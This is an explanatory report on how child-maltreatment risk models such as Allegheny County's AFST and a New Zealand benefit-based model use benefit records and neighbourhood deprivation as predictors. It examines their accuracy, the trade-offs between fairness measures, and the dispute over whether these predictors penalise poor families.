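# Benefit receipt and area deprivation as predictors in child-maltreatment risk models: how they work and whether they are fair

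## How child-maltreatment risk scores are built and used

In child protection, a predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate the chance of a later event linked to maltreatment, such as a child's removal from home. Most of these records are administrative data, which public bodies keep to run services, such as earlier child-protection reports, jail bookings, and records of health programmes and welfare benefits. The model converts a family's records into a numerical score, which staff weigh with whatever else they know when they decide whether to investigate the family, supervise its case more closely or offer it help. Allegheny County, the part of Pennsylvania around Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. It was the first tool of its kind in child welfare, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a web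 page of the county's Department of Human Services (DHS). The tool's builders have published their methods at length.

### From report to placement

A case begins when someone, such as a teacher, police officer or neighbour, reports suspected maltreatment to a hotline. American agencies call this report a referral. Hotline staff either screen it in, which means they decide to investigate, or screen it out. After an investigation, the agency formally decides whether maltreatment occurred, and a positive finding is called substantiation. Some states send reports that look less serious to a second track, "alternative response", which ends without such a finding, according to the Child Welfare Monitor blog article *Child Maltreatment 2022*. The agency may then open a case and provide services. In the most serious cases, a court orders placement, which moves the child into foster care or another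 out-of-home setting.

In the federal fiscal year 2024, US agencies received 4.365 million reports and screened in 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024*. They found 532,228 children to be victims, a figure that counts children rather than reports because one report can name several children. Neglect accounted for 65.4% of the victims and physical abuse for 15.7%, according to the Child Welfare League of America's fact sheet *The Nation's Children* (2026). So the system mostly deals with something a child lacked, such as food, supervision or a safe home, which is part of why poverty is hard to tell apart from maltreatment in the records.

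An agency can use a score at any of these stages, or before the first. Allegheny County also scores newborns. Its Hello Baby programme, which began in 2020, sorts them into three tiers by their predicted chance of entering foster care before age three, and sends a social worker to offer help to parents in the highest tier. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, points out, and the programme's own FAQ concedes, that the people who visit must report any maltreatment they see, so contact with the service can raise the chance of a report.

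Scores help hotline staff choose which reports to investigate. Los Angeles County uses its score only after an investigation has opened. The first aim listed in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022), from the county's child-protection department (DCFS), was to direct supervisors' time during investigations. Other tools pick out open cases for review or map where past maltreatment clustered. The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) proposes broader uses in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), including staffing, recruiting foster carers and matching carers to children.

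### How records become a score

Pennsylvania law divides reports into two types. Child protective services (CPS) reports allege abuse or severe neglect, and the county must start investigating them within 24 hours. General protective services (GPS) reports cover everything else, and the county may choose whether to investigate them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) helps only with that choice. GPS reports made up 79% of the county's referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017), by the team that built the tool, describes how screeners could already look up everyone named in a call across the county's databases but had no settled way to weigh what they found, so one screener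 might count a father's recent jail term and another might ignore it.

The team first took reports from April 2010 to April 2014 and matched the people in each one to county files on child protection, jail, juvenile probation, public benefits and behavioural health (which covers mental-health care), and to census figures on poverty in each ZIP code. The resulting table had 76,964 rows, one for each child in each report, so a report about two siblings made two rows.

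The team then chose the target outcome, the recorded event that the model learns to predict. It settled on placement within two years, because deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model (21 children in about five years) and substantiation meant little for GPS reports. The first version of the tool also included a second model, which predicted repeat reports about children whom the county had screened out. The team dropped that target from the second version, which replaced the first in late 2018. Caseworkers and a judge decide on placement, so it is at best a proxy for harm.

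Predictors are the information the model uses to compute the score. For each child, parent, alleged perpetrator or other adult in a report, the team counted events over the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days, and noted whether the person had ever appeared in a given file and for how long. This produced more than 800 candidate variables.

Fitting the model means choosing a weight for each predictor so that the weighted sum tends to come out high for children who later went into placement and low for the rest. In symbols the sum is

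b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is a predictor and each b after the first is its weight. A fixed S-shaped curve then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The first version used a standard method of this type, probit regression. To thin out the variables, the team refitted the model on 50 random samples and kept those whose weights were large relative to their statistical error, using a cut-off that it called "rather arbitrary". Of the 800, 112 survived.

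In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the tool's second version. They started with 451 variables and narrowed them to 126 using LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so shrinks the weak ones to exactly zero. They fitted the weights on 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%, keeping all the children from one report in the same group. In the first version, some siblings had been split between the two groups, so the test data partly repeated the training data and the published accuracy was too high.

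In 2017, Vaithianathan and colleagues warned against reading the weights left in the final model as a list of causes. When two predictors rise and fall together, the method may keep one and drop the other, so a strong predictor can be missing from the model. The same caution applies to any claim that a particular benefit record "drives" a score.

The team ranked the predicted probabilities and divided them into 20 bands, each holding 5% of the scored children, because a raw probability such as 0.23 is not much use to a busy screener. The scores are relative, with 20 marking the top 5%. In the second version's test data, about 55% of the reports with a score of 20 led to a placement within two years. The screener sees one score per report, the highest for any child on it. If one sibling scores 6 and another 18, the report scores 18.

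The last step is to set a threshold, which is a policy decision. Allegheny County DHS described its current rules in a 2024 research summary. If a report scores 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to screening the report in. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it defaults to screening the report out. Supervisors can override either default and, according to the county, regularly do. The low-risk rule was much narrower in 2019, when it required a score below 11 and no child under 12. Only 4% of referrals met it.

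Only 15% of scored children have scores of 18 to 20, but 24% of referrals met the high-risk test in 2019. This is probably partly because each referral takes the highest score among its children, so a referral that names four children can meet the test if any one of them scores high enough.

Investigators never see the score. The county's web page describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model estimates the chance that a judge will order a removal. Staff who do see the score may not give it much weight. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded middling scores, noticed very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

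### What the accuracy figures mean

Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the second version's high-risk flag on referrals that they had held back from training. Scaled to 1,000 families with one report each, and rounded, their results look like this:

| | A child placed within two years | No child placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged high-risk | 113 | 125 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
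| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

All 1,000 are families whom the county investigated. The table leaves out reports that screeners turned away, where placement is rarer.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged families in which a placement followed (113 out of 238, or just under 48%). Sensitivity is the share of all placements that were in flagged families (113 out of 211, or about 54%). The false-positive rate is the share of families without a placement that the tool flagged (125 out of 789, or about 16%). Those 125 families are more than half of all flagged families but less than a sixth of families without a placement, so critics and defenders of the tool can both quote correct figures that give opposite impressions.

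Lowering the threshold would identify some of the 98 missed placements but add to the 125 false alarms. Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that families wrongly marked as high-risk may face needless intrusion and stigma, while those wrongly marked as low-risk may miss services and go on to suffer abuse or neglect.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks children across the whole range of scores, without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen child who later went into placement has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The second version of the AFST reached 0.76, so it put about one such pair in four in the wrong order. The AUC was 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for other children. Two more complex methods, random forests and XGBoost, did about as well overall (0.763 and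 0.758). The team preferred LASSO partly because a plain list of weights is easier to put into service.

A model is calibrated across groups if families with the same score have the same rate of the target outcome in every group. If a score of 18 corresponded to a 40% placement rate in one group and 25% in another, it would overstate the second group's risk relative to the first's. In 2019, Vaithianathan and colleagues found a small gap of this kind and concluded that non-Black children were scoring slightly too high compared with Black children.

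A calibrated risk score can still have very different false-positive rates across groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of every 1,000 families in group A go on to a placement, compared with 100 of every 1,000 in group B. Suppose too that in both groups, the score flags half of the families who go on to a placement, and half of the flagged families go on to one. The score then wrongly flags 150 of the 700 families without a placement in group A (about 21%), compared with 50 of the 900 in group B (about 6%).

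- In group A the tool flags 300 families, 150 of them wrongly. The false-positive rate is 150 out of 700, or 21%.
- In group B it flags 100, 50 of them wrongly. The false-positive rate is 50 out of 900, or 6%.

Flagged families are equally likely to have a later placement in both groups, but among families with no later placement, those in group A are nearly four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Better software will not remove this conflict as long as the two groups' placement rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more. The same applies to richer and poorer families wherever their placement rates differ.

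### The older checklists

Most US agencies don't use models of this kind. Instead, a caseworker fills in a form with fixed questions. Each answer adds points or leads to a set recommendation, and the form produces a risk level or a decision. The best-known family of such forms is Structured Decision Making (SDM), which Samant and colleagues found in 34 states and the District of Columbia in 2021. Kentucky's hotline still uses an SDM intake form, according to the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (October 2026).

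Caseworkers fill in checklists themselves, so the forms have to be short, and two people may fill in the same form differently. A model like the AFST draws most of its information from databases, so it can use over a hundred variables without anyone typing them in, and it gets its weights from local historical data. ACF calls the manual tools slow, error-prone and of "minimal predictive accuracy". Allegheny County DHS cites figures from California, where 74.9% of the 7% of children whom a model ranked as riskiest later went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group at the top of the SDM scale.

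The gap is wide, but the county that cites it uses a competitor to SDM. The comparison also scored both tools on later contact with the child-protection system, which is what models of this type learn to predict, so it is better evidence of how well the tools predict that contact than of how well they identify children in danger. The fairness of checklists is also disputed. Samant and colleagues note that a sample SDM form from California includes a question about whether a caregiver has ever been arrested, and arrests disproportionately affect Black communities.

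### How widely agencies use the models

In the most recent state-by-state count, Samant and colleagues found in 2021 that agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered predictive tools, and that agencies in at least 11 states were using them. Some of those tools are no longer in use.

Later figures are less complete. In December 2025, 21 agencies attended an ACF meeting on the subject, and only four of the states represented (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania) had counties that used the models, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*. That list may be wrong about Oregon, which shut its programme down in June 2022 according to Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). In June 2026 FREOPP, a think tank that favours the models, named as users two Pennsylvania counties, at least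 three in Colorado, Los Angeles County and the whole state of Idaho. It did not include New York City, which StateScoop counts as a user.

StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reported in August 2026 that still "only a handful" of agencies used predictive analytics, but the number is set to grow. The grants went to eight states (Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas), the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each recipient gets roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot due to start on 30 September 2026. Some of the pilots concern foster placements or paperwork rather than scoring families at the hotline. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires each recipient to explain how it will re-examine its model's weights and check that its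 risk threshold suits its jurisdiction.

### The predictors in dispute

Every agency that builds such a model must choose which records to use, and most of the disagreement is about three kinds. Benefit receipt is a record that a family member gets or once got means-tested or disability support, as cash, food or medical cover. An area deprivation index ranks small areas by how disadvantaged their residents are, though some models, including the AFST, use a local poverty rate instead. Prior contact covers earlier reports, investigations, services and placements, whether or not anyone found maltreatment.

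Any of these predictors may help identify children in danger. But they also reflect a family's poverty, its neighbours' poverty or past official scrutiny, none of which is something a parent has done to a child. The fairness question is how far a score built from them ranks families by danger to their children, how far it ranks them by poverty, ethnicity and past scrutiny, and whether an agency may justly use it to decide which family to investigate first.

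## Welfare-benefit records as predictors

### A model built on the benefit system

Four years before Allegheny County started using the AFST, some of the researchers behind it tried the idea in New Zealand. *Vulnerable Children* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the government could automatically score young children's risk of maltreatment from the records it already held on families who claimed benefits. The study used old, anonymised data, so nobody acted on the scores.

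New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development linked its benefit records to those of the child-protection agency, then called Child, Youth and Family. The sample contained 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had started on a main working-age benefit, such as the Unemployment Benefit, before the child turned two. It excluded families who received only tax credits or supplementary payments.

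The team designed the model to calculate a new score whenever a family started or changed benefits, or reported a change in who was looking after the child. They called the period after each of these events a "spell", and the sample contained 103,397 spells. A benefit office has to know who lives in a household, so its records can show changes that matter to a child. In the team's example, a child's score starts low and then jumps because the caregiver has a new partner with a history of neglect.

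The model was designed to predict whether a child would have an official finding of neglect or of emotional, physical or sexual abuse by their fifth birthday. The team built 224 candidate predictors and kept 132. *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (2013), the journal version of the study by Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, reports that nearly 45% of the candidates described the main caregiver, 37% the caregiver's partner and 18% the child. One candidate was the share of the past two years that the caregiver had spent on unemployment benefit, and another was the partner's share on sickness benefit. Others came from child-protection and justice files, such as findings that the caregiver was abused as a child, or the partner's criminal record.

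Every family in the data had claimed a benefit, so claiming alone could not distinguish one family from another. Their scores depended on which benefits they had claimed and for how long, and on their household characteristics and other records. The model reached an AUC of 0.76.

For every 1,000 children born in New Zealand in those years, the results are roughly as follows. "Top-scored" means the child's first spell was among the riskiest fifth of all spells.

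| | Finding by age five | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a benefit by age two, top-scored | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| On a benefit by age two, scored lower | 25 | 253 | 278 |
| Not on a benefit by age two, so no score | 9 | 661 | 670 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

The top-scored children were about 5% of all children in the country, and they accounted for 37% of the children who later had a finding (20 of 54). Separately, about 37% of the top-scored children had a finding, so the other 63% or so of the top-scored children were false positives.

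The table also shows why benefit records appeal to people who build these models. A third of children had been on a benefit by age two, and that third included 83% of the children with a later finding. About 13% of them had a finding, compared with 1.4% of the rest. The gap could come from more maltreatment or from closer official attention. Either way, 285 of the 330 children who had been on a benefit had no finding. Among the tenth of spells with the lowest scores, the rate was 1.7%, close to the rate for children whose families never claimed.

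In this design, only children in families that claim benefits get a score, so all 32 false alarms are in those families. Their false-positive rate is about 11% (32 of 285), while the rate for everyone else is zero. The nine children from better-off families who had a finding (third row) could never get a high score, so they would miss any useful help that a high score brought. Vaithianathan and colleagues listed this as a limitation. They also wrote that using data collected to assess benefit claims "raises concerns" and that the scores could stigmatise claimants.

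When the team fitted separate models for different kinds of finding, the models predicted neglect better (AUC 0.79) than physical or sexual abuse (AUC 0.68). Neglect is the category most closely tied to material hardship, so records of hardship may well predict it best, but the study did not test how much the benefit variables contributed on their own.

Vaithianathan and colleagues wanted to use the scores for prevention, by offering high-scoring families a voluntary programme such as the Nurse Family Partnership, in which nurses visit first-time mothers at home. In one trial, the programme had cut maltreatment findings by 46%. They estimated that if it worked as well in New Zealand, offering it to the riskiest tenth would cost about £26,000 for each case of maltreatment avoided, compared with £99,000 for offering it to every family on benefits. They expected far fewer ethical problems with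 a voluntary offer than with anything compulsory.

### From a payment record to a variable

In Allegheny County, a family gets a score because someone has called the hotline about it, whether or not it claims benefits. Benefit records only help to set the score. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a package of reports on the tool, includes the full list of variables in version 1, which was in use from August 2016 to November 2018. That version's placement model and repeat-report model both used benefit records:

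| Programme | What it provides | Variables in the placement model | Variables in the repeat-report model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP (food stamps) | Help with buying food | 6 | 2 |
| TANF | Cash for poor families with children | 6 | 1 |
| SSI | Cash for disabled or older people with little income | 4 | 3 |
| Other medical assistance | Publicly funded health cover | 0 | 9 |
| All benefit variables | | 16 of 71 | 15 of 59 |

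One benefit variable appears in both models, so 30 of the tool's 112 variables, more than a quarter, are benefit variables. Screeners saw the higher of the two models' scores, so the benefit variables in either model could affect the score they saw.

The developers recorded each benefit programme in up to three ways. An "ever" variable is 1 if the person has ever received the benefit and 0 if not. A "now" variable is 1 if the person is receiving it when the report comes in. The third type gives the share of the past one, two or three years during which the person received it. The developers created these variables for the different people in a report, such as parents, alleged perpetrators and other children.

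Suppose that someone reports concern about a girl, and the report also names her brother and their mother. The whole family has received food stamps for the past six months and never before. In the placement model, the brother's food stamps set four predictors:

- "ever" is 1
- the share of the past year is 50%
- the share of the past two years is 25%
- the share of the past three years is about 17%.

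None of the 16 benefit variables in the placement model describes the child the tool is scoring. Nine describe other children in the report, three describe parents, two describe alleged perpetrators and two describe other people. This is probably because members of a household tend to receive benefits together, so a sibling's record carries nearly the same information as the child's own, and selecting both would have added little to the model.

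The list has one set of food-stamp variables for "other children" and a smaller set for "other victims". If the screener records the brother as a second victim, his one-year share and his "ever" variable drop out of the girl's score, and his remaining variables get different weights. The county's frontline staff had told the developers that the choice of whom to record as a victim was "somewhat arbitrary". Two identical families with the same benefit history could therefore get different scores because their screeners recorded the brother differently.

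### Why a weight is not an effect

It is tempting to look at such a list and ask how much food stamps add to a score. There is usually no single answer. The placement model has three variables for a parent's TANF history, and the published list does not give their weights, so the ones below are invented:

| Mother's TANF history | Ever received (+0.20) | Receiving now (−0.30) | Share of past year (+0.25) | Added to the sum |
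|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never received it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped two years ago | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Started a month ago | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Received it all year and still does | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.25 | +0.15 |

With these weights, TANF raises the score of a mother who left the programme long ago and lowers the score of one who has just joined it. Looking at only one of the weights would be misleading, because the −0.30 lowers the score and the +0.25 raises it.

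Overlapping variables also make the individual weights unstable. The shares of the past one, two and three years spent on benefits are nearly the same for many families, so the fitting procedure can put a large positive weight on one and a negative weight on another and still make almost the same predictions. Vaithianathan and colleagues warned in 2012 that whether a predictor came out positive or negative in the New Zealand model might depend on the selection method or on slight changes to the cut-offs. Their 2012 report gives the cut-off for dropping a variable as a p-value (a measure of how easily chance could explain a result) of 0.02, while their journal article on the same model gives a much more lenient 0.20.

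Even a stable weight would not show how a benefit affects families, because it reflects differences between families who match on every other variable in the model. A negative weight on current TANF would mean that, among reported families with similar ages, histories and neighbourhoods, those receiving TANF had fewer placements. The cash may have helped, or poor families who were not receiving it may have had worse problems that also kept them from applying. A positive weight would be just as ambiguous. Neither result would describe benefit claimants in general, because the data covered only reported families.

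The argument over the AFST has sometimes confused the effect of benefits on children with the effect of a benefit record on the score. Anyone with the full set of weights could work out exactly how a benefit record affects any family's score, but the weights do not show how benefits affect children. For a parent worried about an investigation, the effect on the score is what matters.

### The argument over whether benefits raised the score

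In January 2018 *Wired* published an excerpt from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which criticised the AFST. A letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) quoted her central charge that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". According to the letter, claiming public benefits raised the score in many cases, which could discourage parents from seeking help.

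The county published a rebuttal on 31 January and, on an older version of its web page, described it as correcting "numerous inaccuracies". It set out its position on benefits in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), which it updated that August. The county wrote that receiving benefits such as SNAP or TANF was "protective" for 45% of families, meaning that those families had lower scores than similar families who did not receive them. It added that no benefit raised or lowered a score by itself, because the result depended on who had received what, for how long and how recently, and the variable list supports this last point.

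Eubanks (2018) argued in a reply on 16 February that if benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, as the county said, they raised it for the other 55%, leaving most families more exposed to investigation.

Eubanks got the 55% figure by subtraction, and it is correct only if benefits changed every family's score. Some scores probably stayed the same. There were only 20 bands, and the screen showed only the highest score in each report, so a small change in one child's predicted risk might not have changed the score shown. If the county's figure is right, benefits raised the score for at most 55% of families.

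The 45% is hard to check too, because the FAQ does not explain how the county chose "similar families" or give the size of the differences. A drop in score from 9 to 8 and one from 18 to 17 would both count towards the 45%, but only the second would take a family below a cut-off of 18. The word "protective" is also a poor choice because it suggests that benefits made children safer, although the tool's developers had said that even researchers could not interpret the weights.

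Publishing the weights would have settled most of this. Eubanks wrote that the county and the developers refused her direct request for them. According to the variable lists in the county's 2019 package, the weights are available on request.

The two sides were closer on the broader point that the data over-represented poor families. Eubanks quoted Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office, as saying "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton added that all the county's data systems were biased but that the data could still help protect children. Eubanks wrote that her larger objection was that the databases left out families who pay for help privately.

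### What version 2 dropped and what it added

Version 2, which replaced version 1 in late 2018, had no SNAP, TANF or SSI variables. The published reason was technical, though the timing might suggest a concession to Eubanks. Vaithianathan and colleagues explained in 2019 that the benefits data had changed over time and no longer matched the data used for version 1. They also removed most of the mental-health and addiction variables because officials had redefined the diagnostic categories.

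This kind of mismatch matters because the model's weights stay fixed when the data change. Suppose "receiving medical assistance now" was true of 30% of parents in the historical data, and a change in how the state sends its records makes it true of 50%. Every newly recorded parent then gets the full weight for that variable, although nothing in the family has changed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged that some variables had changed significantly while version 1 was in use, and that its early checks had not been good enough to monitor the tool. It did not identify which benefit fields had changed or estimate how many scores were affected. Some families may have been scored on benefit records that no longer meant the same thing as those used to build the model.

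The team planned to restore the mental-health and addiction data in a new form, but announced no such plan for benefits. (The tool's AUC rose from about 0.70 to 0.76 between the two versions, though so much else changed that this cannot show what the benefit records had been worth.)

However, version 2 added birth certificates, which the county had not been receiving when the team built version 1. The certificates recorded the parents' ages and education, whether the mother was married, whether she smoked, and who paid for the birth. Version 2 has separate variables for payment by Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), private insurance and other sources. The county classifies these variables as birth records and states in its documents that version 2 excludes public-benefits data. But Medicaid is a means-tested benefit, so by any ordinary definition the model still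 used one record of benefit receipt.

The new variable is harder on families than the old ones in one respect, because it never changes after the birth. A TANF share falls as the months off benefit add up, and it reaches zero after one to three years. If Medicaid covered the delivery, the new variable is still 1 when the child is 15, even if the family has been comfortably off for a decade. The published list does not show the size or direction of the variable's weight. Version 2 also kept a measure of neighbourhood poverty, so household income could still affect the score through both variables.

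The county documents cited here do not show whether the tool uses benefit records today. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) mentions "subsequent versions" after the first, which suggests that version 2 was not the last. The county's current web page describes the tool as using "integrated data" from the county's data warehouse, but gives no version number or list of predictors. The warehouse includes public-benefit records, according to *Using Integrated Data to Support Practice*, Allegheny County Department of Human Services slides made after version 2 was introduced, so the county could have restored the benefit variables.

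### Families who pay privately

Removing SNAP and TANF did not address Eubanks's larger objection, because public agencies mostly record the services they fund. The county's slides describe its mental-health and substance-use records as covering "Medicaid & Uninsured" clients. A parent who sees a private therapist through an employer's insurance does not appear in them. The same slides list data from one commercial health insurer, so the warehouse has some data on private care, but the county's FAQ on the AFST mentions only publicly funded treatment.

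The way the tool handles missing information makes the problem worse. In version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues set a variable to zero if the data needed to calculate it were missing. For some types of data they added a second variable to mark the gap, which lets the model treat "unknown" differently from "none". The markers that received a weight cover facts such as the child's age, the father's education, the mother's smoking and the local poverty rate. None covers treatment, and a marker could hardly do so, because the county cannot know that a private patient's records exist.

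Take two mothers who each attended 12 sessions of treatment for addiction. One is on Medicaid and the other has private insurance, and they had the same cover when their children were born. Assuming that each session counts as one event, the tool would have recorded them like this:

| | Mother on Medicaid | Mother with private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions attended | 12 | 12 |
| Version 1: number of treatment events | 12 | 0 |
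| Version 2: "no behavioural-health history" | 0 (false) | 1 (true) |
| Version 2: Medicaid paid for the birth | 1 | 0 |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rest of each mother's record adds up to −1.0 and that the "no history" variable has a weight of −0.3. On the standard logistic curve, a common version of the S-shaped curve that turns a sum into a probability, the predicted risk is 27% for the mother on Medicaid and 21% for the mother with private insurance. If the Medicaid birth variable adds another 0.1, the first mother's predicted risk rises to 29%. If the weights had the opposite sign, the privately insured mother would have the higher predicted risk.

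For the second mother, 21% may be the better prediction. The model predicts whether a mother will keep or lose her child, and she probably has more money and so a better chance of keeping hers. But the two mothers had identical treatment, so if the model is right to give them different predictions, it is separating them by income.

Version 2 contains another group of variables that depend on contact with public services. Three of them record whether the child, another child or another person in the report had a number in the county's client index before the report came in. The county gives these numbers to people whose records are in its data warehouse, and someone could get one through an earlier child-protection report or a drug-treatment programme. A family that has always paid privately for services may have no numbers.

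Some families have so few records that the tool cannot score them. In April 2017 this applied to about 10% of incoming reports, for which the county held only basic details such as age and address. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), over the life of version 1 staff screened in 23% of unscored reports for investigation, compared with 31% of those with a low score and 41% of all reports. The missing records did not necessarily cause the difference, since these families also had no earlier reports against them and their cases may have been milder.

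The county defends the AFST by arguing that screeners could already look up these records before the tool existed, and that the tool only weighs them more consistently. On this view, the gap in the records is a flaw in the county's data in general, and going back to unaided judgement would not fix it.

Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who wrote the ethical review of the tool for the county, accepted a version of this defence. They wrote that if staff were already entitled to see the data, the tool was "a new and more effective way of doing something already permitted". They recognised that consent was a problem, since people who need essential services may have no real choice about handing over their information. But they thought that a call to the hotline gave the county some reason to look, which it would not have had if it scored every child at birth. By that reasoning, the New Zealand design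 is harder to justify, because it would have scored most of its children at or before birth without anyone reporting a concern. The county describes the review as independent, although both reviewers belonged to the consortium that won the contract to build the tool.

The defence works better against the complaint about privacy than against the complaint about fairness. The tool counts a mother's publicly funded treatment every time, not only when a screener happens to notice it. That makes decisions more consistent, but it also means the gap between public and private patients affects every family the tool scores. Dare and Gambrill made their argument depend on how far the tool used information that "a diligent call screener" could have found. A diligent screener would probably have found a mother's stay in a treatment programme, but she is much less likely to have worked out what share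 of the past three years a girl's brother had spent on food stamps.

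## Neighbourhood deprivation as a predictor

Version 2 of the AFST dropped food stamps and cash welfare but kept a measure of neighbourhood poverty. Area measures are easy to add to a model because nearly every hotline report includes an address and governments publish the figures for free. Unlike benefit records, they also cover families who pay for everything privately. Their drawback is that part of a family's score then depends on who its neighbours are.

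### From an address to a number

The AFST sorts ZIP codes into bands by poverty rate and gives each band its own weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living in a ZIP code with under 10% poverty adds nothing to a family's sum, 10% to 20% adds 0.1, and above 20% adds 0.3. A family in a ZIP code with 19% poverty gets 0.1. If it moves across the road into one with 21%, it gets 0.3, the same as a family in one with 45%. ZIP codes exist for delivering mail, and many contain more than 10,000 people, so one rate can cover both a public-housing estate and a street of expensive houses.

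Composite indices combine several measures and usually describe smaller areas. England's Index of Multiple Deprivation (IMD), which the housing ministry last updated in October 2025, ranks 33,755 areas of roughly 1,500 people each. It has seven parts: income and employment (22.5% of the weight each), health and education (13.5% each), and crime, housing and the living environment (9.3% each).

The English index relies heavily on benefit records. Its income part mostly counts people on low incomes whose families claim means-tested benefits such as Universal Credit. Its employment part counts working-age people on out-of-work benefits. Together these two parts make up 45% of the index. The health part also draws on disability benefits.

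| Measure | Area it describes | Main ingredients | Counts benefit claimants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP-code poverty rate (AFST) | ZIP code | Income | No |
| IMD 2025 (England) | About 1,500 people | Seven weighted parts | Yes, heavily |
| NZDep2018 (New Zealand) | A few hundred people or fewer | Nine census-based measures | Yes, in one of the nine |
| Area Deprivation Index (US) | Census block group, usually 600 to 3,000 people | 17 census measures of income, education, work and housing | No |

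Hannan and colleagues showed in 2023 that home values dominate the rankings of the US index, so a poor neighbourhood in an expensive city such as New York can rank as well off. If an agency switched from a poverty rate to this index, some of its poorest districts might move down the risk scale even though the families there had not changed.

A deprivation index that counts benefit claimants partly repeats a family's own benefit record. Suppose a mother in England starts to claim Universal Credit, and a model uses both her benefit record and the Index of Multiple Deprivation (IMD). Her claim would change her own benefit variable at once. When the ministry next updated the index, the claim would also slightly raise her area's deprivation, and so her neighbours' scores. If an agency removed the benefit variable but kept the IMD, the model would still include benefit receipt as a neighbourhood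 average.

### Area averages and individual families

Suppose that 6% of poor families and 2% of other families harm a child, wherever they live. Take two areas with 1,000 families each. In the first, 40% of the families are poor, and in the second, 10% are.

| | Harm among poor families | Harm among other families | Harm among all families |
|---|---|---|---|
| First area (40% poor) | 24 of 400 | 12 of 600 | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |
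| Second area (10% poor) | 6 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

A score based on area alone gives every family in the first area a risk of 3.6% and every family in the second a risk of 2.4%. A better-off family in the first area has a true risk of 2%, so the score overstates its risk by 80%. A poor family in the second area has a true risk of 6%, so the score understates its risk by 60%. The score also ranks the better-off family as the higher risk, although the poor family's true risk is three times as high.

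The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating an area's average as a fact about the people in it. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy, yet immigrants were less likely to be able to read than people born in the US. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

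The error has a practical cost. If an agency could visit 500 of these 2,000 families and chose them at random from the first area, it would expect to find 18 of the 60 that harm a child. If it knew which families were poor and visited all 500 of those, it would find 30. (It would also be visiting 470 poor families who had harmed nobody, which is a different objection.)

In this example, poor families have the same risk in both places, so a model with complete data on family poverty would give the area a weight of zero. Real records of family poverty have gaps, and the area rate partly substitutes for the missing information, especially for families with few records. Allegheny County left some reports unscored for lack of records. If it had scored them, neighbourhood poverty would have been one of the few predictors available.

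The two averages also cannot show why the areas differ. They would be the same if something about the areas themselves gave poor and better-off families alike a risk of 3.6% in the first area and 2.4% in the second. To separate the effect of family poverty from that of the area, a researcher needs data on both the family and the area.

### Deprivation and intervention in the UK

The best-known evidence on area deprivation and child protection comes from the UK, where the social-work researcher Paul Bywaters and his colleagues matched children's postcodes to deprivation indices. They studied children in care and children on child protection plans, which English councils draw up for children they judge to be at risk of significant harm. *Child Welfare Inequalities* (2014), by Bywaters, Brady and colleagues, found that in the English Midlands, children in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods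 were 11 times as likely to be on a plan, and 12 times as likely to be in care, as children in the least deprived tenth.

The Child Welfare Inequalities Project, a larger study that Bywaters led, found a gap between the most and least deprived neighbourhoods of more than ten to one across the UK and about twenty to one in Scotland. Rates rose with each step up in deprivation. The project found that in England about one child in 60 was in care in the most deprived neighbourhoods, compared with one in 660 in the least deprived.

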